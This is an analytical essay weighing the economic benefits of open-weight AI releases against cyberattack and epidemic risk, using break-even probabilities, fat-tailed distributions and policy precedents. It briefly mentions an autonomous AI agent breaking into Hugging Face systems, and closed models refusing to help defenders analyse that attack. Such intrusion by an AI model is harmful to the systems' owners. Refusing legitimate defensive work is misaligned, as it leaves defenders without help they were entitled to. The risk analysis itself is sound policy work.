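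The report renewed the July argument over open models. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) described the argument as one between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wants the United States to develop more open models, and Amodei, who wants more caution.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, gave a more specific reply on 6 October. He wrote that more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it, and he thought this weakened the case for banning open models. This evidence is relevant but not strong, because a month is a short time and attackers who run a model on their own machines leave no record with its developer.

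Companies disclosed so many critical software flaws in October that people called the month "Black October". Lambert (2026) took this as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, though he thought the strain on security teams looked like "the system working". The disclosures don't show how much open weights contributed, because closed models find flaws too. Defenders using one closed model, Mythos Preview, had found more than 10,000 in critical software. To measure what open models added, investigators would have to learn which model attackers used and whether a closed one would have helped them as much.

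### What is known about biology

Hacking is the best-measured part of the problem, but an epidemic would cause far more deaths. AISI warned that its cyber results do not support conclusions about other abilities, and there appears to be no comparable published estimate for biology.

Available evidence suggests open models are not far behind in biology either. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. It also found that AI models now do better than experts with PhDs at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing protocols and solving laboratory problems. In 2025, OpenAI treated its closed ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology. By June 2026, the open model GLM-5.2 had roughly the overall ability of GPT-5.2, a closed model released several months after ChatGPT Agent.

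According to Zhang, Anthropic said in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Four months later, GLM-5.2 matched that model at hacking. It may not have matched it in biology, because two models with similar general ability may have learned very different amounts of virology. A government institute could check by giving open and closed models the same biology tests and publishing only how far the open models lag.

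### If an equal model would arrive six months later

In the opening example, a release saved its users $5 billion a year and, at an added chance of 1 in 10,000, had an expected loss of $1 billion a year. Suppose another developer would publish an equally capable open model six months later. The release then adds only six months of savings ($2.5 billion) and six months of risk ($0.5 billion), so its net benefit is $2 billion instead of $4 billion. If the added chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss over six months is $5 billion, and the net harm is $2.5 billion instead of $5 billion.

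The short lead halves the result in both cases but doesn't change its sign. So if someone else will release a similar model soon anyway, that is a reason for a developer to think its decision matters less, but not a reason to release the model.

The net benefit can change sign if the benefits and the risk last for different lengths of time. Suppose the rival's model is equally useful to businesses, but its developer has removed the dangerous biology capabilities, and no equally dangerous open model would appear for two years. The release still adds only $2.5 billion of savings, but at a probability of 1 in 10,000 its expected loss is now $2 billion. The net benefit falls to $0.5 billion, and a slightly higher probability would make it negative.

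The date of the rival's release is also uncertain. If it is equally likely to come after six months or after two years, the average wait is 15 months. An open release may also cause later models to arrive sooner, because other developers learn from it or train on its outputs. Some of the risk those models add is then due to the earlier release.

T can be much shorter than AISI's four to seven months, because T depends on when the next equally capable open model would appear, while AISI's figure measures how far open models trail closed ones. GLM-5.2 had the highest hacking ability of any open model when it came out on 16 June. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, and CAISI found that K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. If Moonshot would have released K3 even if GLM-5.2 had not been released, GLM-5.2 added about six weeks of risk from hacking.

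Open models' lag behind closed ones still matters because it gives defenders time to prepare. When a release makes a capability openly available sooner, the added period of exposure is also the most dangerous, since defences are least ready at the start.

Hedlin argues that if the United States gave up on open models, Chinese ones would spread anyway and might be more dangerous, so the government should pay American developers to make safer open models. This would help ordinary users, who might otherwise build on a model with weak safeguards. It would do less to prevent mass-casualty misuse, because an attacker can choose the most dangerous model available, even if few other people use it. A safer American model reduces that risk only if it leads other developers to publish fewer dangerous models or to adopt its safeguards.

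### Many small increments

NTIA warned about a long run of releases that each add very little risk, and a simple example shows how large the total can get. Suppose a rule allows any release that raises the yearly chance of an epidemic by no more than 5% of its current level. The first release could raise Righetti's 0.15% to about 0.158%. After 40 such releases, all allowed under the rule, the chance would be seven times as high, at just over 1.05%. That increase is as large as the full difference between his estimates without and with the AI model.

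Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Wallace and colleagues could compare gpt-oss with R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 because other companies had already released those models, and later developers could compare their own models with gpt-oss.

Supporters of the marginal method can reply that it still gives a single developer the right answer. If 39 other companies will release their models anyway, withholding one removes only a small part of the total risk. But developers partly create the situation they are predicting. If each company releases its model because it expects the others to, all of their predictions come true, even if every company would prefer that everyone stopped.

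A government that can influence many releases should therefore assess them as a group. It could compare every new model with what was available on a fixed date, such as the start of 2025, or limit the total added risk. Either approach is hard to apply fairly, because the developer that crosses the limit may have added no more risk than the others. One country also cannot enforce either approach on other countries.

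Developers can also set a capability threshold that stays fixed even as other companies publish stronger models. Tse and colleagues, in a framework co-written with Z.AI, argue that such thresholds should be more cautious for open models than for closed ones, because the same dangerous capability is more likely to be misused when the developer can't control the model after release. They add that the largest models take so much computing power and expertise to run and modify that well-resourced attackers would account for most of the misuse.

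### Closed weights, safeguards and DNA screening

In its 2025 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts how much safeguards would help. Their median estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% when they imagined that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. Adding safeguards to that scenario lowered it to 0.4%, removing about nine-tenths of the increase.

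Those safeguards covered both AI models and DNA synthesis. The law required frontier models to have closed weights, and their developers added protection against jailbreaks, the prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help. Major economies also required companies that make DNA to order to check their customers and look for suspicious requests.

The drop from 1.25% to 0.4% does not show what closing weights would achieve, because DNA screening might account for most of it, though the drop is sometimes useful as a sign that experts think the risk is manageable. Suppose DNA screening and the other part each multiply the risk by the same factor, about 0.57. Whichever came first would lower the risk from 1.25% to about 0.71%, a drop of 0.54 percentage points, and the other would then lower it to 0.4%, a drop of 0.31 points. The benefit of each part therefore depends on whether the other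 is already in place.

Even an estimate for the first part alone would combine the effects of closed weights and better jailbreak protection. Closing a model's weights would achieve little if anyone could easily jailbreak it, and jailbreak protection is of little use if people can remove it from their own copy.

The result does not apply to a single release for two further reasons. First, the scenario covers all frontier models, but a developer that withholds one model leaves the others available. Second, DNA screening applies to everyone who orders from a company that screens, including people who never use AI, so part of the reduction may be in the 0.3% risk that existed before the imagined AI models.

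Screening also affects how much risk a release adds. If it stops half of the attackers whom an open model would otherwise enable, the release adds half as much risk, and the developer gives up none of the benefits. Screening is especially valuable when dangerous open models are already in circulation, because it doesn't require anyone to control the weights.

### What filtering training data can do

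A developer can also try to make the weights less dangerous by removing certain material from the training data. If a model never learned much virology, a user can't unlock that knowledge later. Casper and colleagues report that this protection survives small amounts of fine-tuning better than trained refusals do, and that one filtering method took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model. But that method also removed many harmless documents.

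Filtering training data seems to work best when it covers a whole field of science. It has done less for narrow scientific topics and for general habits such as refusing harmful requests. The gpt-oss result fits this pattern. OpenAI reused an older filter for hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of some biology data, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability without that reduction. Wallace and colleagues concluded that filtering had produced no easy gains. But a model can learn a lot from half of a very large dataset, so this is weak evidence that removing a subject entirely wouldn't work.

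Hacking knowledge is much harder to filter out, because defenders need to understand the same flaws that attackers exploit. Removing it would also remove one of the main benefits of open models.

Even in biology, filtering training data only delays a determined user. With enough new examples and computing power, someone can teach a model what its developer left out, and a model that can search the web may be able to look up some of it. Larger models may also need stricter filtering because they may learn more from whatever remains, but this is unclear. A developer may not discover that its filter failed until after an expensive training run.

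However, a delay may be enough to stop an attacker with little money or expertise. Righetti expects most would-be attackers to give up within a few months, and having to retrain a model first would give them another reason to stop. A well-filtered release may then add almost no biological risk while keeping most of its commercial value, though it doesn't reduce the risk from unfiltered models that people have already downloaded.

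## Putting benefit and harm into one sum

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt compared the harms and benefits of open weights in dollars. He estimated that open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if all such models were closed and had strong safeguards. At $1 million to $10 million per death, the expected loss is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset that loss, open weights would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1% to 1% more than a closed release of the same models would, and Greenblatt doubted that they could.

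He still thinks such releases would probably do more good than harm. He expects them to help outside safety research and raise public awareness, which would reduce the larger risk of AI systems taking control from humans. But he does not advocate them, because the deaths would be a grave harm and the benefit is uncertain.

### Where the 100,000 deaths come from

Greenblatt had in mind pandemics like Covid-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. He thought open models of this kind would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1%. An increase of exactly 0.1% would add 0.001 × 30 million, or 30,000, expected deaths a year, less than a third of his total.

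The rest must come from a higher probability, deadlier pandemics, or both. The added chance would have to be 0.33% a year if each pandemic killed 30 million people, or the average pandemic would have to kill 67 million if the added chance were 0.15%. Greenblatt pointed to the small chance of a pandemic far worse than Covid-19 and to the possibility that one attack would inspire others, but he did not say how much each contributes. He called the estimate quite uncertain because it depends on how many people with even slight competence would try.

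Greenblatt also believed that experts would give similar figures, but the reviewers of Righetti's report mostly gave lower ones. Their median estimate was that an AI model that coaches lone attackers would add about 6,000 deaths a year. Righetti reports that the subject experts among them came closer to Greenblatt's figure in a scenario where AI also helps discover new viruses, with a median estimate of 68,000 total deaths a year.

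Greenblatt's doubt about the benefits looks well founded for the savings measured so far. World output is about $110 trillion a year, so the $24.8 billion that users of closed models could have saved by switching is about 0.02% of it. Users of open models actually save at most 0.001%. The long-run 2.2% of GDP that Özcan and colleagues cite for open-source software would easily exceed Greenblatt's threshold, but that threshold applies only to the benefit open weights add over a closed release of the same model.

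### The break-even probability

Nobody knows the added chance of a catastrophe well enough to put one figure into the sum. An analyst can instead ask how high it would have to be for the harm to cancel the benefits. The two are equal when the added chance, multiplied by the loss from one event (L), comes to the yearly benefit (B). The break-even probability is therefore:

p* = B ÷ L

If the true added chance is above p*, the expected harm is larger than the benefit. In the opening example, a benefit of $5 billion and a loss of $10 trillion give a break-even probability of 1 in 2,000, so the benefit of release was larger than the expected harm at 1 in 10,000 and smaller at 1 in 1,000.

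The table uses two sizes of epidemic, Righetti's 2.5 million deaths and Greenblatt's 30 million. At $8.75 million per life, the losses are $21.9 trillion and $262.5 trillion.

| Yearly benefit | Roughly equal to | Break-even chance a year, 2.5 million deaths | Break-even chance a year, 30 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Upper range of what open-model users save now | 0.0046% (1 in 22,000) | 0.0004% (1 in 260,000) |
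| $24.8 billion | Latent savings in 2025 | 0.11% (1 in 880) | 0.009% (1 in 10,600) |
| $100 billion | 0.1% of world output | 0.46% (1 in 220) | 0.038% (1 in 2,600) |
| $1 trillion | 0.9% of world output | 4.6% (1 in 22) | 0.38% (1 in 260) |

The highest figure in the table is 12,000 times the lowest. Two people who agree on how dangerous a model is can therefore disagree about releasing it, if one compares latent savings with a moderate epidemic and the other compares realised savings with a second Covid-19.

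### How much of the AI risk open weights would have to cause

Righetti's main scenario adds 0.9 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic. Harm would equal benefit if the part of this increase caused by open weights matched the break-even probability. For benefits of $24.8 billion and 2.5 million deaths, that probability is 0.113 percentage points, or about 13% of the increase. With the same number of deaths, the share is 0.5% for benefits of $1 billion and 51% for $100 billion. Benefits of $1 trillion would exceed the harm even if open weights caused the whole increase.

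Open weights would cause 13% of the increase if the safeguards on closed models could stop just 13% of the extra attacks, which is a low threshold. If the safeguards could stop 80%, open weights would add 0.72 percentage points, and their benefits would have to reach about $157 billion a year to compensate.

But the scenario describes a model that helps an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates make a virus, and no published trial has found one that does. The laboratory trial with novices implied that the best models of mid-2025 raised the annual chance of an epidemic by only about 0.013 percentage points. At $21.9 trillion per epidemic, this is an expected loss of just under $3 billion a year from all AI models, open and closed. The latent savings are more than eight times as large. The realised savings are $350 million to $1.23 billion, so they exceed the harm from open weights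 only if open weights cause less than about 12% of the expected loss at the low end of that range, or 43% at the high end. Even for models that barely helped novices, then, whether the benefits exceed the harm could depend on whether an analyst counts latent or realised savings.

The 13% also depends on how one summarises Righetti's results. It is based on the averages of his inputs, which imply 22,500 additional deaths a year. His own total of 12,000, which looks like a difference between medians, would raise the share to 24%, and the reviewers' 6,000 would raise it to 47%. If the subject experts' 2,000 is right, the latent savings exceed the harm even if open weights cause all the additional deaths. Righetti also gave a range of 0.1 to 10 percentage points for the increase. At 0.1 points, the latent savings exceed the harm whatever share of the increase open weights cause. At 10 points,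 open weights would need to cause only about 1% of the increase for the harm to match the savings.

### What moves the answer

The next table starts from $24.8 billion in benefits, 2.5 million deaths and a value of $8.75 million per life, and changes one or two assumptions at a time.

| Assumption changed | Break-even chance a year | Share of Righetti's increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11% | 13% |
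| Realised savings of $350 million to $1.23 billion | 0.0016% to 0.0056% | 0.2% to 0.6% |
| $3 million per life | 0.33% | 37% |
| $1.3 million per life | 0.76% | 85% |
| Economic damage of $0.57 million added per death | 0.11% | 12% |
| 30 million deaths | 0.009% | 1% |
| Savings of $1.23 billion and $1.3 million per life | 0.038% | 4% |

The choice between latent and realised savings affects the result most, changing it by a factor of 20 to 70. Latent savings should be counted only to the extent that keeping models open will eventually lead people to switch. But an analyst who values the benefits missing from the realised figure, such as research and private use, at $20 billion a year could defend a total close to $24.8 billion without counting any latent savings.

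The value per life is a moral choice as well as an empirical one. The $8.75 million is based on American guidance, while most victims of a pandemic would live elsewhere. In an appendix, Righetti lists lower values for worldwide use. Valuing each year of life at $100,000 and assuming 30 lost years per death gives $3 million. Valuing each lost year at four times the world's average yearly consumption gives about $1.5 million. Scaling the value to people's incomes gives $1.3 million, but implies that preventing a death in a rich country is worth more than preventing one in a poor country.

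Anyone who uses a lower value for each life because most of the world is poor should also adjust the benefits for income. A dollar matters more to a poor family than to a company in California, and much of the measured saving goes to businesses in rich countries. Lowering the value of the lives but not of those dollars biases the sum towards release.

A government that counts only its own citizens can reach the opposite conclusion from one that counts everyone. Suppose Americans make up 4% of the 2.5 million dead and receive half of the $24.8 billion. The American loss is then 100,000 lives, or $875 billion, and the break-even chance is 1.4% a year, more than the whole increase in Righetti's scenario. Releasing the models would look worthwhile to the US government even if open weights caused all of that increase, because most of the harm would fall on other countries.

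Economic damage adds little to the total loss unless each life is given a low dollar value. Righetti estimated that an epidemic with 2.5 million deaths would cost about $1.43 trillion in lost output over two years, or 1.3% of a year's world output. That is $0.57 million per death, which adds about 7% to the loss if each life is valued at $8.75 million and 44% if each is valued at $1.3 million.

Lost output also grows more slowly than deaths. In McKibbin and Sidorenko's 2006 model, which Righetti cites, a pandemic that kills 1.4 million people costs 0.8% of world output in its first year, and one that kills 142 million costs 10.5%. The economic loss is thus only about 13 times as large when a hundred times as many people die. This may be partly because people stay at home even when few are dying. In a World Bank estimate for a pandemic as severe as that of 1918, efforts to avoid infection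 account for two-thirds of the economic loss. A deliberate attack might frighten people more than a natural outbreak, so these figures may be too low for small epidemics. They also leave out lost schooling and lasting illness.

### Losses larger than the world economy

If each death is valued at $8.75 million, a pandemic that kills 30 million people causes a loss of $262.5 trillion, more than twice the world's annual output. Nobody could pay that much, which might suggest that the method has failed.

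The value of a statistical life may still work here, because it is meant for small changes in risk and the decision concerns a small chance of the pandemic. Suppose a release adds 0.01 percentage points to the yearly chance. Expected deaths rise by 3,000 a year among 8.2 billion people, so each person's risk rises by about 1 in 2.7 million. At $8.75 million per life, avoiding that increase is worth about $3.20 to each person, or $26 billion in total. The $262.5 trillion is an intermediate figure in this calculation, and nobody would have to pay it.

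The method still has two problems. Many people could not spare even $3.20 a year to avoid so small a risk, which is a reason to use a worldwide value. The method also treats 30 million deaths in one pandemic as equal to 30 million deaths in separate accidents. A pandemic on that scale could overwhelm hospitals, interrupt food supplies and bring down governments, and what a person would pay for a slightly safer job does not measure those effects.

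Some analysts may prefer to limit the loss to a year of world output, or $110 trillion. This raises the break-even chance for $24.8 billion from 0.009% to 0.023%. But at $8.75 million per life, 12.6 million deaths are enough to reach the limit, so any deaths beyond that number would add nothing to the loss.

### Break-even sums for counterterrorism

US agencies faced a similar problem when they had to justify security rules after the September 2001 attacks. They could estimate what a rule would cost, but not how many attacks it would prevent. In *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, LaTourrette and Willis (2007) worked through the example of a proposed requirement for US citizens to show a passport or similar document when they enter the country by land.

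The estimate of expected yearly loss from terrorism came from a model built for insurers, which combines thousands of possible attacks with experts' judgements of how likely each is. The model's standard estimate was 450 deaths and $1.3 billion in property damage a year. Valuing a life at $3 million or $6 million and adding injuries brought the total to between $2.7 billion and $5.2 billion. The rule would cost roughly $360 million a year, so it would have to reduce the expected loss by 7% to 13% to pay for itself. If the true risk were half as large, the rule would have to reduce it by 14% to 26%.

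The 13% share for open weights is also a break-even figure. If keeping all such models closed would cost $24.8 billion a year, the policy would have to remove 13% of the risk that AI adds to break even. LaTourrette and Willis warned that regulators can use a break-even figure to see what a rule needs to achieve, but not to predict what it will achieve. Someone must still estimate how many attackers would give up without an open model and how many would get around a closed model's safeguards.

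Their work also suggests that a sum that counts only epidemics is incomplete. They counted many kinds of attack together because terrorists who can't use one method may turn to another, which moves the risk without reducing it. Open models could also affect chemical, anthrax and infrastructure attacks. Including these would raise the expected harm and lower the break-even chance of an epidemic. But if some attackers who lose access to an open model turn to bombs, closing the weights prevents less harm than the epidemic figures imply.

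An analyst can also express the result as a number of attacks. An article in Slate calculated how many attacks would have to take place to justify the increase in American spending on homeland security. This form is easy to understand and suits a measure aimed at one kind of attack. For measures with wider effects, LaTourrette and Willis found it less informative because it ignores how likely the different attacks are.

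American practice is not a strong model to follow. According to *The Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security Focused Regulations*, security rules have mostly not faced the cost-benefit tests that are routine for transport and environmental rules, partly because the probabilities involved are so poorly understood. *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* quotes a 2010 National Research Council review that found no risk analysis methods at the Department of Homeland Security adequate to support the department's decisions.

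### The assessment of gain-of-function research

The American debate over gain-of-function research is a closer precedent in subject matter. This research gives a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily, to study them. In 2014 the US government paused funding for some such work on influenza and coronaviruses. As with open models, the benefits included scientific knowledge and better defences, and the feared harm was a pandemic.

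The National Institutes of Health commissioned the firm Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research, along with a separate analysis of the ethics, according to NSABB (2016), a federal advisory board on biosecurity. Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, described an eight-month study with a quantitative assessment of accidents, a semi-quantitative assessment of deliberate misuse, and a separate assessment of benefits. Each part needed its own data and methods, so the study had no common unit for subtracting harm from benefit.

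It did apply the marginal principle, by measuring how much risk the modified viruses added to that of research on ordinary strains. But Gryphon's staff later explained that too much data was missing to estimate the absolute probability of an accident, so they could only give relative risks. Relative risks can show that one experiment is ten times as risky as another, but not whether either is worth doing, because the probability of an accident in each is still unknown.

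The study suggests that an official assessment of open models would probably also not produce a single total. Keeping the parts separate lets readers see which ones rest on data and which on judgement. But officials must then weigh the parts informally, and may give a benefit or risk far more weight than any stated figure would support. A break-even table is a reasonable compromise because it leaves the probability open but still shows what a decision to release or withhold implies about it.

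Even with such a table, a regulator would need an agreed level of acceptable risk. Tse and colleagues note that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that whether the benefits outweigh the risk depends partly on how much risk the decision-makers will tolerate.

### A 2026 model of the full comparison

The only attempt in 2026 at the full sum for open models appears to be a mathematical one. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, compared four policies: keeping a model closed, giving it to selected defenders before publishing the weights, publishing the weights with safeguards at once, and publishing them with almost no restrictions. The value of each policy is, in outline:

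welfare = discounted sum of (yearly benefits − yearly harm) − one-time loss from irreversibility

The yearly harm depends on who has the capability. If a developer withholds its model, well-resourced attackers may steal it or find a substitute, while many defenders have to wait longer. In Commey's baseline, attackers need 1.05 years on average to get a substitute and defenders need 1.43 years. After one year, 61% of attackers and 50% of defenders would have one, so an immediate release would have increased defenders' access more than attackers'. Withholding can still be the better policy if it stops enough would-be attackers who have no other way to get such a model.

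In the baseline, the best policy was to give defenders a head start of 1.72 years and then publish the weights with safeguards. Commey also tried 2,048 other combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards immediately was best in 43.6% of them, giving defenders a head start first in 31.3%, keeping the model closed in 18.3%, and publishing with almost no restrictions in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities, and they depended heavily on how widely the assumptions were varied. Keeping the model closed was best in 7.7% of cases when the ranges were narrow and in 32.3% when they were wide.

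Commey chose the size of the catastrophic loss instead of estimating it, so the model can't be used to determine whether the benefits exceed the risk of a catastrophe. In the baseline, publishing with safeguards brings benefits of 0.34 units a year and a one-time expected loss of 0.38 units. If 0.34 units stood for $24.8 billion, the loss would be about $28 billion, the same as the expected loss from a single 0.13% chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people. Someone who thinks the true chance is ten times higher would have to raise the loss term, which might change the ranking.

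Commey's argument about delay is also stronger for hacking than for epidemics. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face. Closed models refused to analyse the attack because the evidence contained real malicious commands, so the company's staff finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own machines. Commey notes that one case can't show how often such refusals happen, but being able to finish the analysis was a real defensive benefit of open weights. Unlike a state or a criminal group that can steal a closed model, the lone attackers in Righetti's scenario have few other ways to get a model without safeguards, so withholding the weights could delay them for much longer. Most defences against an epidemic, such as vaccines and DNA screening, also depend much less than defences against hacking on whether thousands of separate organisations can download a model.

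## How rare, very large disasters drive the average

Righetti's figure of 2.5 million deaths is an average over epidemics of different sizes. Most would kill fewer people than that, but a few would kill many more. How much those few contribute to the average depends on how quickly the probability of an epidemic falls as its size increases. If it falls slowly, most of the average can come from epidemics larger than any on record. Two analysts who agree about every past epidemic can then still disagree tenfold about the average, and therefore about whether to release a model.

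### When the largest possible event sets the average

The simplest description of such risks is the Pareto distribution. It gives the chance that an event is larger than some size x as:

P(size > x) = (m ÷ x)^a

Here m is the smallest size counted and a is the exponent. If a is 0.5, multiplying the size threshold by 100 makes events above it 10 times as rare. If a is 1.5, it makes them 1,000 times as rare.

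When a is greater than 1, probability falls faster than size rises, so larger and larger events add less and less to the average, which settles at a × m ÷ (a − 1). When a is 1 or less, each tenfold step in size adds at least as much as the step before, so the average grows without limit unless size is capped. For deaths, the cap is at most the world's population.

If the exponent is 0.5 and disasters range in size from a minimum of m to a maximum of M, the average size is the square root of m × M. The table sets m to 10,000 deaths and includes results for an exponent of 1.5 for comparison.

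| Largest epidemic allowed | Average deaths, exponent 0.5 | Average deaths, exponent 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million deaths | 316,000 | 29,100 |
| 100 million deaths | 1 million | 29,700 |
| 8 billion deaths | 8.9 million | 30,000 |

Raising the cap from 10 million to everyone alive multiplies the first average by 28 and raises the second by 3%. With an exponent of 0.5, half of all epidemics still kill fewer than about 40,000 people, whichever cap the analyst chooses. At the highest cap, fewer than 1 in 100 epidemics kill more than 100 million people, but these account for 89% of expected deaths.

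Past events are a poor guide to an average like this. A record of 50 such epidemics would have a 64% chance of containing none above 100 million deaths. An analyst who averaged a record without one would get a figure far too low and could not detect the error from the data.

### Four centuries of epidemics

Real epidemics seem to have an exponent below 1. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, studied 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. They had a death toll and a duration for 182, and knew or presumed that the rest were small. They calculated each epidemic's intensity, the number of deaths a year per thousand people in the world. The intensities fitted a generalised Pareto distribution, which behaves like an ordinary Pareto distribution for large events, with an exponent of about 0.71. At that exponent, an epidemic ten times as intense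 is only about five times as rare. The fit changed little when they randomly altered each recorded intensity by up to 50% to allow for errors in old records.

The data come from a world with little modern medicine. Marani and colleagues left out epidemics that vaccines or effective treatments had ended, so they excluded everything after 1945. They also left out AIDS, malaria and Covid-19 because these were still active. To estimate present risk, they combined the old distribution of epidemic sizes with the number of outbreaks from 2000 to 2019, and concluded that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 flu should now occur about once in 400 years. This estimate assumes that medicine has changed how often epidemics happen but not their relative sizes.

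Marani and colleagues did not say how far the curve extends beyond their data, so anyone who wants an average has to choose where to end it. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, used a corrected version of the curve and cut it off at 17.8 deaths per thousand people a year, based on the highest credible estimate for the 1918 flu, 100 million deaths over three years. At today's population, that rate would mean about 140 million deaths a year. They then tried other cut-offs, valuing each death at $1.3 million.

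| Cut-off | Expected yearly loss from deaths | Expected yearly loss of economic output |
|---|---|---|
| Half as high | $339 billion | $90 billion |
| 17.8 deaths per thousand a year | $519 billion | $112 billion |
| Twice as high | $640 billion | $114 billion |
| None, up to human extinction | $1,283 billion | $118 billion |

Removing the cut-off multiplies the loss from deaths by 2.5 but raises the loss of output by only 5%. The effects differ because output losses in the historical pandemics that Glennerster and colleagues compared rose with intensity to the power of 0.46, so an epidemic ten times as deadly reduced output by only about three times as much. Dividing 0.71 by 0.46 gives an exponent of about 1.5 for output losses. Because this is above 1, the average output loss converges to a finite value. An analyst can therefore mostly ignore the largest epidemics when estimating economic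 damage, but not when estimating deaths.

Righetti compared several sources, including these two, to choose his number of deaths per epidemic. Most gave averages between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, though one study of influenza gave a much higher figure. When he excluded epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the averages fell to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. If he had used this lower range instead of 2.5 million, open weights would have to cause between 29% and 79% of the risk that AI adds in his main scenario, up from 13%, to cancel $24.8 billion of yearly savings.

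### Why the median is the wrong number for the sum

The median is the value with half of the possibilities above it and half below. It is a natural summary of what will probably happen, but it can be very different from the mean, which is the expected value. If a policy has a 51% chance of killing nobody and a 49% chance of killing a million people, the median is zero deaths and the mean is 490,000.

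Righetti's figure of 14,000 deaths a year is a median, according to the caption of his summary chart. Multiplying his parameters gives about 28,000, but even that is probably below the mean, because some of the parameters look like medians too. For example, he estimated that 0.3 per million PhD biologists would try to make a virus in a given year, with a range from 0.03 to 3. The estimate is ten times the bottom of the range and a tenth of the top, which is where the median of a lopsided distribution often lies.

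A common choice for such ranges is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. It often arises when someone multiplies many uncertain factors, as Righetti does. If σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, then:

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

The more uncertain the analyst is, the further the mean lies above the median. For the PhD biologists, σ is about 1.4, so the mean is about 2.7 times the median, or 0.8 attempts per million. Unlike a Pareto distribution with an exponent below 1, a lognormal distribution always has a finite mean, but the choice of cut-off can still matter. Righetti told his reviewers that a lognormal curve running from 100,000 to 10 million deaths has a mean of 2.7 million, and that cutting it off at 10 million lowers the mean to 1.7 million.

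Righetti's 90% interval for the main scenario is 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year. A lognormal curve fitted to that interval has a mean of about 79,000, more than five times his headline figure. About half of this mean comes from the top 5% of values, which lie above the interval. The same method gives a mean of about 9,000 deaths a year without the AI model, so the AI model adds roughly 70,000.

This estimate is rough. The fitted curve has a median of 19,000, while Righetti's results have a median of 14,000, so the curve does not match them exactly, and a small difference in the top few percent would change the mean a lot. Righetti could resolve the uncertainty by publishing the average of his simulations.

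The choice of summary statistic can reverse a decision. Suppose that open weights bring $50 billion in benefits a year and cause 30% of the added deaths, and that each death counts as a loss of $8.75 million.

| Summary of Righetti's results | Added deaths a year | Harm from open weights | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the medians | 12,000 | $32 billion | Release |
| Averages implied by his parameters | 22,500 | $59 billion | Withhold |
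| Difference between the fitted means | 70,000 | $184 billion | Withhold |

Combining the views of several experts raises a similar problem. The median estimates from Righetti's reviewers imply 6,000 additional deaths a year, but lognormal curves fitted to their 90% intervals imply about 48,000. Taking the median across a group also gives no extra weight to someone whose estimate of the risk is a hundred times higher than the others'. This keeps one careless answer from distorting the result, but it also means the result barely reflects that person's estimate if it is right.

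The probability of an epidemic needs the same care as its size. An analyst who thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% should use the average, 5.05%, to calculate expected harm. Using 1%, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, would understate the expected harm by a factor of about five.

The mean depends heavily on guesses about extreme cases, so people sometimes prefer the median. That dependence is a good reason to report both, and perhaps to doubt whether expected value alone should decide the matter. But the median can't replace the mean, because a government that accepted many such risks on the basis of medians would, on average, suffer more deaths than it had planned for.

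### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The average in all these examples was finite, though sometimes very uncertain. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that the average may not be finite for some catastrophes. His main example was global warming, but he also quoted the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, who listed bioterrorism among disasters whose probability is often unknown.

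Weitzman's argument supposes that future warming follows a bell curve, but that scientists do not know how wide the curve is. They have to estimate its width from limited data and average over all the widths that remain possible. The widest curves supply most of the extreme outcomes, so the combined curve has a fatter tail than a bell curve of any known width. More data would help with ordinary outcomes but much less with extreme ones, because there are no observations of disasters outside past experience.

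The next step concerns how much people dislike losses. Economists often measure the wellbeing, or utility, that people get from consumption c as:

U(c) = c^(1−α) ÷ (1 − α)

A larger α means stronger aversion to risk. If α is above 1, utility falls towards minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. When the tail is fat enough, the probability of near-zero consumption falls more slowly than the loss of utility grows, and the expected loss is infinite, a result Weitzman called the dismal theorem. Taken literally, it implies that society should give up almost everything it has today to secure a little more consumption in a catastrophe.

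Weitzman didn't recommend doing that. He avoided the infinite result by limiting how bad the worst outcome could be, using a figure like the value of a statistical life but for civilisation as a whole. The answer then depends heavily on this figure, which is presumably very large and nobody knows how to measure. Weitzman's lesson was that a fat-tailed risk, unlike a thin-tailed one, may have no point beyond which rarer events hardly matter.

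### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010), he simplified the mathematics by assuming that the probability density of very low consumption is proportional to c^k, where a smaller k means a fatter tail. Expected utility is then finite whenever k + 2 is greater than α, which measures how strongly people dislike extreme losses. For example, it is finite when α is 2.5 and k is 1.5, but not when α is 3.5 and k is 1. The theorem's result therefore depends on α as well as on how fat the tail is.

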